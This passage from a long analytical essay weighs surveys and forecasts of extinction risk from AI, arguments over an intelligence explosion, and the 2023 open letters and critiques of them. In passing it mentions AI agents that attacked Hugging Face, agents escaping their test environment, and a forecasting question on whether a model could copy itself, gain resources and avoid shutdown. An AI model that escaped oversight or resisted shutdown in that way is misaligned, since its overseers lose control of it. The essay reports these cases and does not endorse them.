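| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
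| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Newspapers reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but the survey question behind that figure also covers futures in which people survive but are left powerless. The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The median in the middle row, for losing control of AI, is twice the median for all the ways in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. The forecasters who rated an invasion of Poland followed by a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone made a similar mistake. The researchers' forecasts of when AI would surpass people had the same weakness. They gave even odds by 2047 when asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about all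 occupations.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them reflected "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for people who would. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others pointed to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and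 gives a high priority to AI risk.

Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to a further question about how good or bad such machines would be in the long run. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. But the three extinction questions in the table did not require respondents to assume that the machines would exist, and their medians were no lower.

Grace answered the charge of bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The survey invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People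 who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5%.

A small group of worried researchers cannot have produced the median, because removing everyone with even a moderate interest leaves it unchanged. This is a good defence of the sample, but it also supports Dietterich's other complaint. Some of the remaining respondents could not remember ever thinking about the question, and they gave the same answer as everyone else. Many people may write down 5% for something they consider unlikely but are unwilling to rule out.

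Such estimates can depend heavily on how a survey asks for them. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), cites a survey experiment in which the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the result and think that technical training may make the effect smaller among AI researchers, though nobody has run the same test on them.

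Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard, and their median answer before the event was about 50%. Machine-learning researchers' estimates have been fairly steady. Their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2% from a separate survey in 2019.

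AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are old for such a fast-moving subject. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By the autumn of 2026, about three years later, AI was helping to solve problems of that kind. Their error about the pace of progress is a reason not to treat them as reliable forecasters, though it does not show that they underestimated the danger.

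### Superforecasters and specialists

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who first identified superforecasters, tried to address this by asking them for forecasts. Between June and October 2022, he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, disease or climate. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for persuading others.

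The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. Individual answers varied far more, from less than one in a million at the fifth percentile to 37% at the ninety-fifth. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

The superforecasters had proved their skill, but mostly on questions that could be checked within a year or two. The specialists knew the technology, but people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to choose a career studying that danger. The forecasts also can't be scored, because humanity's survival to 2100 would not refute either 0.38% or 3%, and extinction would leave no one to do the scoring. The organisers therefore rewarded participants partly for predicting what the others would say, which encourages people to think about other people's arguments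 but does not show who is right.

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Worry about extinction does not seem to make short-term forecasts less accurate. In a separate survey, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and their median forecast of AI's performance at research-related tasks in 2025 was mostly accurate. But a person can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a superintelligent system would act against its makers.

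In 2023 the Institute then tried to find out why the groups disagreed. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and paid them to read the other side's best arguments, talk to each other and look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues, who reached a similar diagnosis of the disagreement from podcasts, cite the exercise as one that took months and produced little agreement.

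Participants expected hardly anything that could happen by 2030 to bring the two sides together. One of the most promising questions was whether independent testers would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by about one. The two sides were closer on the distant future. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected slower progress and more time to correct mistakes, and they wanted stronger evidence before accepting a claim with no precedent.

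The participants in that study knew the arguments, but Field found that many AI researchers do not. Field's respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they cannot. A researcher who sees it as a tool can give a low probability without considering why a machine might resist being switched off. Explaining instrumental convergence might change some minds, but the Institute's sceptics had heard the explanation at length and their estimates moved by only 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance of the arguments cannot be the whole reason for the disagreement.

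### Thorstad against the intelligence explosion

The likelihood of extinction depends heavily on whether AI that improves AI would set off the runaway growth that Good predicted. In both 2016 and 2023, the survey's median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for such growth was broadly correct. Thorstad argued in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which first circulated in 2022, that this estimate is far too high. He thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have offered very little.

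His best argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that keeping computer chips improving at a steady exponential rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s, which makes those decades of progress a less promising precedent for an explosion. Other obstacles are that chips are approaching physical limits, and that a research project can go only as fast as its slowest part, so speeding up everything else soon stops helping. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only steady gains in performance. For example, a chess program's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time its hardware doubles in speed.

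Davidson and others who model the feedback loop accept that ideas get harder to find, but reply that AI also enlarges the research workforce, and that progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it can do in a month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. Progress would explode, with all the later doublings arriving within four years of the start, until some physical limit intervened. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

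This reply weakens Thorstad's main argument without proving that an explosion will happen. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is too recent to settle it. The reply is also weaker against the point about bottlenecks than the point about ideas, because a bigger workforce still has to wait for its experiments.

Luuk simulated that delay in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). In the model, intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test next, but each test takes the same time whoever chose it. A researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time. When each test took a hundred times as long, as a laboratory experiment might compared with a computer program, even a researcher who always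 picked the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. The model leaves out the possibility that a cleverer researcher would invent a quicker test. Luuk concedes that purely digital work can go much faster. AI research is largely digital, though it still needs chips and long training runs. Thorstad's bottlenecks are therefore a stronger reason to doubt sudden leaps in biology or engineering than in AI itself.

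Even if Thorstad is completely right about the intelligence explosion, the risk would remain. Carlsmith's six premises do not mention an explosion. Slower growth would give people more time to notice and correct failures, which is a good reason to assign lower probabilities to the fourth and fifth premises but little reason to lower the third.

### Using the numbers in policy

No government should choose a policy because the estimated risk is 5% rather than 2%, since rewording the survey question can change the answer by more than that. The estimates are more useful for testing sweeping claims. They disprove the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously. An advocate who tells the public that experts expect extinction is also wrong, because the typical expert in these surveys thinks it unlikely.

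Some policies are worthwhile under most of the estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, even though such an accident may kill nobody. On the expected-loss argument, a government that accepted the superforecasters' figure would have reason to pay for safety research and independent testing if it thought they would work. That conclusion would look doubtful only if the figure were thousands of times lower, and some critics think the risk is that low.

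A probability of extinction is not enough to justify more drastic measures. A long pause in AI development would delay new medicines and might let a less careful country take the lead, so its merits depend on how serious those drawbacks are and on whether the time gained would make AI safer. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But when asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

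In that year's *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Dietterich, one of the report's senior advisers, asked for careful study of each risk, which is one way to get that data sooner.

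Governments can also use forecasts that people can check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. That forecast may be no better than the ones about extinction, but people will be able to find out, and a government can decide in advance how to respond to early signs.

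## 2023: the extinction statement and the charges of distraction and self-interest

Few people read surveys of AI researchers or reports of forecasting tournaments. In the spring of 2023, most of the public first heard that experts feared extinction, through two open letters and a resignation. Many critics replied that the warnings drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, or that the warnings suited the companies building it. These critics did not discuss how likely extinction was.

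### From the pause letter to the Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose the pause. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Bengio, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. The list grew from about a thousand names in the first days to more than 30,000, but no leading company paused.

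The letter does not mention extinction. The signatories asked whether people should build minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilisation. They also asked about machine-made propaganda and the loss of jobs. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought they were asking for too little. He wrote in *Time* on 29 March that the world should stop developing advanced AI altogether.

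At the start of May, Hinton left Google. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but might be soon. He had come to think digital minds have an advantage over brains because many copies of one model can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them learned. Hinton had not signed the pause letter and did not want development to stop. He expected more benefits than risks in the short term, and thought China would take the lead if the United States paused.

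The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence, hoping that it would attract wider agreement than a long letter. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a pause, a law or any other remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 names on the first day. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel that had been sceptical about loss of control in 2009, also signed.

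### The charge of distraction

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published the first detailed reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March. The pause letter had cited their 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as a way to tell real images and text from synthetic ones, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter ignored several harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make their products, synthetic media were spreading and reproducing old forms of oppression, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

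Gebru and colleagues also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes machines seem to act by themselves, which shifts blame away from the companies that build them and choose to release them. They wanted the law to make those companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists whose work the companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the systems produce.

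The letter did address some of these harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and called for companies to be liable for the damage their systems cause, though they left out exploited workers and stolen data. The accusation of hype is much weaker now. In 2023 a reader could reasonably doubt that AI competed with people at general tasks, but by late 2026 it was completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The point about blame has held up better, since OpenAI could hardly have excused itself after the attack on Hugging Face by saying its agents had made their own decisions.

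Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told *The Atlantic* in June that the fear of extinction was "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She thought people were using it to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for exposing bias in facial recognition, argued that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' attention from the existing harms. Four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* added that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people copy one another in deciding where to direct it.

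The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a more moderate case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the Statement appeared. They granted that recent advances might have made it more likely that some future system would wipe out humanity, but doubted that this was as urgent as an ongoing pandemic or the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine.

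They asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depended on some unforeseen scientific advance, more urgent risks should come first. They also pointed out that people using AI could do whatever harm a rogue machine might do, and probably much sooner. Finally, they asked why anyone should trust society to handle the risks of future AI if it would not do the hard work of handling the present ones.

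Their dilemma leaves out Russell's point that a distant danger may still need work now. Their argument about rogue humans is stronger, especially where weapons are concerned, since a terrorist does not need a superintelligent AI to design a pathogen. It applies less well to permanent loss of control, because the police can arrest a criminal and every dictator eventually dies, whereas a machine that had taken power might keep it.

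Lazar and colleagues thought that extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it, and they wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and prepare society for new ones. Müller and Spielkamp later took a similar position for AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They took long-term risks seriously, but thought that people who call AI a saviour and people who call it an existential threat both neglect the question of who is responsible for it.

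### Is attention a fixed quantity?

Advocates replied that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing the risk of extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said society was already grappling with immediate risks, including misinformation and malicious use, and asked governments to confront the risk of extinction too. Bengio had worked on AI ethics well before he warned about extinction, and helped draft a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal in 2018. He has answered that governments need to deal with present and future harms together, and that independent oversight of developers would help with both.

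Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, pointed out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that warnings of extinction could either reduce or increase coverage of AI ethics. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 80 on ethics and 20 on safety. If the total is fixed and safety articles double to 40, ethics articles fall to 60. But if alarm about extinction makes editors print 200 articles, and half of them are about ethics, then ethics articles rise from 80 to 100. Only evidence can show which of these happened, and most people who made the charge of distraction offered none, as did most of the advocates who denied it.

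Häggström also noticed that the complaint came mainly from one side. He had expected to find AI safety researchers telling ethicists to be quiet, but found hardly any. Hinton did say he considered replacement by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but he added that people needed to confront those two problems urgently.

Häggström thought that the quarrel depended on whether the danger was real. If it is imaginary, money spent on it is wasted whether or not it comes out of the ethics budget, and if it is real, asking people to stop talking about it is reckless. He complained that ethicists seldom argued that the danger was imaginary, and he speculated about psychological reasons, such as a habit of opening talks with a joke about the Terminator. This speculation is weak, because an equally plausible story explains why a person whose friends all worry about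 AI would worry too. He also advised his own side to talk less about the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. He thought it simpler to say that people alive today and their families are in danger.

### What happened to AI ethics in 2023

Häggström relies on an analysis posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2023, as do Swoboda and colleagues. Its author worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the safety camp. He compared five kinds of evidence, looking for signs that AI ethics had lost attention or money after the two letters.

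The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park, however, gave more attention to extinction. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with related subjects, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had explained beforehand that other international bodies were already working on those harms.

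The second measure was Google searches. Searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the period of heavy coverage than before it, and searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher. The author then tried to separate the effect of extinction coverage from that of general interest in AI. He estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction raised searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3 standard deviations, lowered those for "copyright" by 0.3, and lowered those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from an average week to about the 62nd percentile. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

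Third, prominent ethicists gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Emily Bender gained many around the time of the warnings. Fourth, foundations kept funding AI ethics work. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The fifth kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism. Concern about climate change does not seem to have stopped countries from cleaning up their air.

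These figures rule out a collapse. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more popular, and AI ethics might have grown even faster in 2023 without the extinction warnings. The statistical model is meant to allow for this general rise in interest, but it assumes that no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which the author admitted was untrue. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so grants made in August may reflect the priorities of the previous winter.

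### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes because researchers choose at random who sees the warnings. Häggström cites an early experiment from 2023 in which reading about AI safety made people more willing to support work on AI ethics. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

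Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about present harms and a third only about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the groups read text in the same style. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later studies, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

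The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected what people thought about present harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the effects should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
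|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, an increase, was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed significance, with a corrected *P* value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. A critic could fairly call that a hint of distraction, but the third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply that the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more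 likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. But the effect of five headlines, measured minutes later, may differ from the effect of three years of news coverage. More importantly, participants could rate every harm on the list highly, so the result may not apply to a minister who can introduce only one bill and has to choose which harm to address.

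The serious versions of the charge concern people who make such choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody has good data on these effects, because a researcher would need to know which bills officials never drafted, which applications a foundation turned down and which problems students would otherwise have chosen for their doctorates. The round tables at Bletchley show that the organisers of a meeting can give extinction most of the agenda. Swoboda and colleagues, who found the charge largely unsupported, accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent loss of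 control. One member of Swoboda's group works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

### Do the warnings sell products?

Other critics thought the warnings were good for business. Soon after the pause letter, Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that OpenAI wanted people to believe its products could remake or unmake the world. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes his explanation that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers.

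The charge of self-interest returned in the autumn of 2026, when a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic put extinction back in the headlines. In the *Fortune* essay *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argued that investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history, and that warnings of extinction make AI sound that powerful. He joked that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely answer some emails. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* made a similar point about Anthropic, which regularly warns of the dangers of AI while raising tens of billions of dollars.

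Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour did not doubt that the people giving the warnings believed them, and Serazio thought the warnings helped to sell AI whether or not anyone intended it. This charge is more plausible than one of conspiracy, but weaker, because true warnings can increase sales too.

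The history does not fit the idea that companies invented the fear. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell. Yudkowsky warned about superintelligence for years before anyone could make money from language models. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI.

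Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger from AI, though they should have been eager to warn of extinction too if such talk were good for sales. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that he was not at all worried about AGI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from AI than any other, compared it to a microwave oven. Musk was the main exception. Serazio's own research also suggests that talk of extinction was not a sales pitch. In the more than 70 television advertisements for AI that he studied, the themes included efficiency and helping people to start businesses, and companies offered to organise book clubs and write children's fan letters.

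It is also not clear that the warnings attracted investment. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people had tried ChatGPT and liked it. In their view, ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

The charge fits the early history of the companies better. Seymour notes that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. OpenAI's founders argued that careful people should build the technology before careless ones did. Anthropic's founders made a similar argument when they left OpenAI. In both cases the warning helped attract money and talented staff, and it probably sped up the race the founders said they feared.

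Altman's later statements also fit a cynical reading. By November 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in an essay the next year the only drawback of AI he specified was its effect on jobs. He may have changed his mind as the technology developed. He may also have found talk of the danger useful while OpenAI needed idealistic recruits, and inconvenient once it had customers and faced regulators. But if so, a mature AI company sells its products by reassuring people, and those who still warn of extinction are not helping it do that.

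### Do they shut out rivals?

In October 2023, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading the fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He said lobbyists could use that fear to argue for rules that only rich companies could afford to follow.

Rules can favour large companies over small ones. Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with annual sales of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of that on the licence. A start-up with sales of $10 million could not pay for it. Altman had suggested licences for the most powerful models when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, two weeks before he signed the Statement. Lazar and colleagues distrusted people who wanted to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted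 as the firefighters". They thought the rules the industry's leaders were proposing would further increase those leaders' power.

The warnings that reached the public that spring do not fit this plan well. The pause would have stopped the leaders and let everyone else catch up. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was asking only for a halt to training models larger than GPT-4, not for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. Very few companies could train such a model, and OpenAI was the most obvious target. If anyone stood to gain commercially, it was a signatory who was behind the leaders, such as Musk, who set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter.

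The signatories of the Statement were also too varied to share one commercial motive. Of the first 50 people listed, 21 worked for technology companies. The other 29 included Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, Alan Robock, who studies the climatic effects of nuclear war, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, though they would gain nothing from American licensing rules. Hinton said that his praise of Google would be more credible if he no longer worked there, and the same is true of his warnings. He was 75 and admitted that he left partly because of his age.

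Gebru and colleagues had already objected that many academics in AI depend on Silicon Valley for money. Some professors do consult for technology companies or hold shares in them, so the number with no stake is at most 29. People at safety organisations have a different interest, since donors pay them because the danger might be real. But ethicists also depend on donors, and Ng has invested in many AI start-ups that strict rules would harm. Dismissing everyone with an interest would leave hardly anybody in the debate.

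When governments proposed binding rules, the largest companies often fought them. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that applied only to very expensive models, as did Ng. A company that wanted safety rules to keep out small competitors should have welcomed a bill that established the principle of such rules, even though it exempted those competitors' models, or at least proposed a stricter one. A subtler version of Ng's accusation is still consistent with this evidence, because a company may like only the rules it helps to write.

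### Do they postpone regulation?

A third accusation, almost the reverse of Ng's, is that talk of extinction gets in the way of regulating AI. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that such talk weakens the case for regulation now and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. In September 2026 Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* made the same charge, that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition to AI and regulation of it. A company gains if lawmakers spend their time on machines that don't exist yet and leave its current products alone.

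OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is some evidence for this. The company wanted governments to oversee future superintelligence but argued that its existing general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. Executives could sincerely hold both views, which would also save them money.

But telling voters that a product might kill them is a strange way to avoid regulation. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that wanted to frighten regulators would also have no reason to stop its staff from telling them about safety risks, but in a 2024 complaint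 that Swoboda and colleagues cite, OpenAI employees alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to do this.

The policies of 2023 do not show much delay either. Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as catastrophic risks, and many of the pause letter's demands, such as liability and independent audits, would have applied to existing products. The accusation is most convincing when made against executives who endorse future rules but oppose present ones. It is weak against advocates outside the companies, most of whom wanted binding rules sooner than the companies did.

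### What a motive can show

Self-interest is a good reason to give less weight to someone's word, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is true. When a tobacco executive said that cigarettes were safe, a sensible listener ignored him and looked at the death rates of smokers. A seller of nicotine gum who said that cigarettes were deadly would have been right, even though he too had a financial interest in being believed.

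The same reasoning limits how far suspicion can lower an estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction from AI, hears several chief executives warn about it, and raises the figure to 5%. The reader then learns that the executives would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings therefore carried no information, and the reader should go back to 2%. The reader has no reason to go lower, because the arguments about goals and control and the experiments on real systems are as strong or weak as before.

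Seymour seems to have recognised this, because he spent much of his essay arguing that the danger is imaginary. He wrote that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers can harmlessly describe its behaviour as if it had goals, but they then start treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. He is right that the word "goal" can mislead, but a thermostat heats the room whether or not it wants to, and Russell's coffee robot and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are just as dangerous whether or not we say they have goals. If Seymour is wrong about machines, the companies' interest in the warnings does not reduce the danger.

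The next day Jacobin also published a reply, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips agreed that the industry exaggerates and that its earlier enthusiasms, such as cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, gave the left good reason for suspicion. But he thought the left should judge the danger on the evidence and be willing to change its mind. He had in mind the agents' escape from their test environment that summer, which OpenAI would certainly not have wanted as publicity.

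## 2015 to 2024: how the warnings reached governments

By the autumn of 2023, heads of government were repeating the warnings. On 13 September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the Statement on AI Risk to the European Parliament. Six weeks later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it at the Royal Society in London (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Nine years earlier, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, hardly anyone in government had thought about the subject.

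Some critics think a small, well-funded movement brought this about. But ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, AI ethics researchers had been talking to governments for years, and AI companies and the rivalry with China also affected policy.

### The open letter of 2015

In early January 2015, AI researchers, economists and lawyers met privately in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, organised the conference with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped to found both organisations, paid for it, according to CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre.

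The letter that came out of the meeting was mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and more than 11,000 people eventually signed.

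People who disagreed about much else signed this document, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom as well as LeCun, Etzioni and Jensen Huang. Horvitz and Selman also signed, and the drafters cited their sceptical AAAI panel as a precedent.

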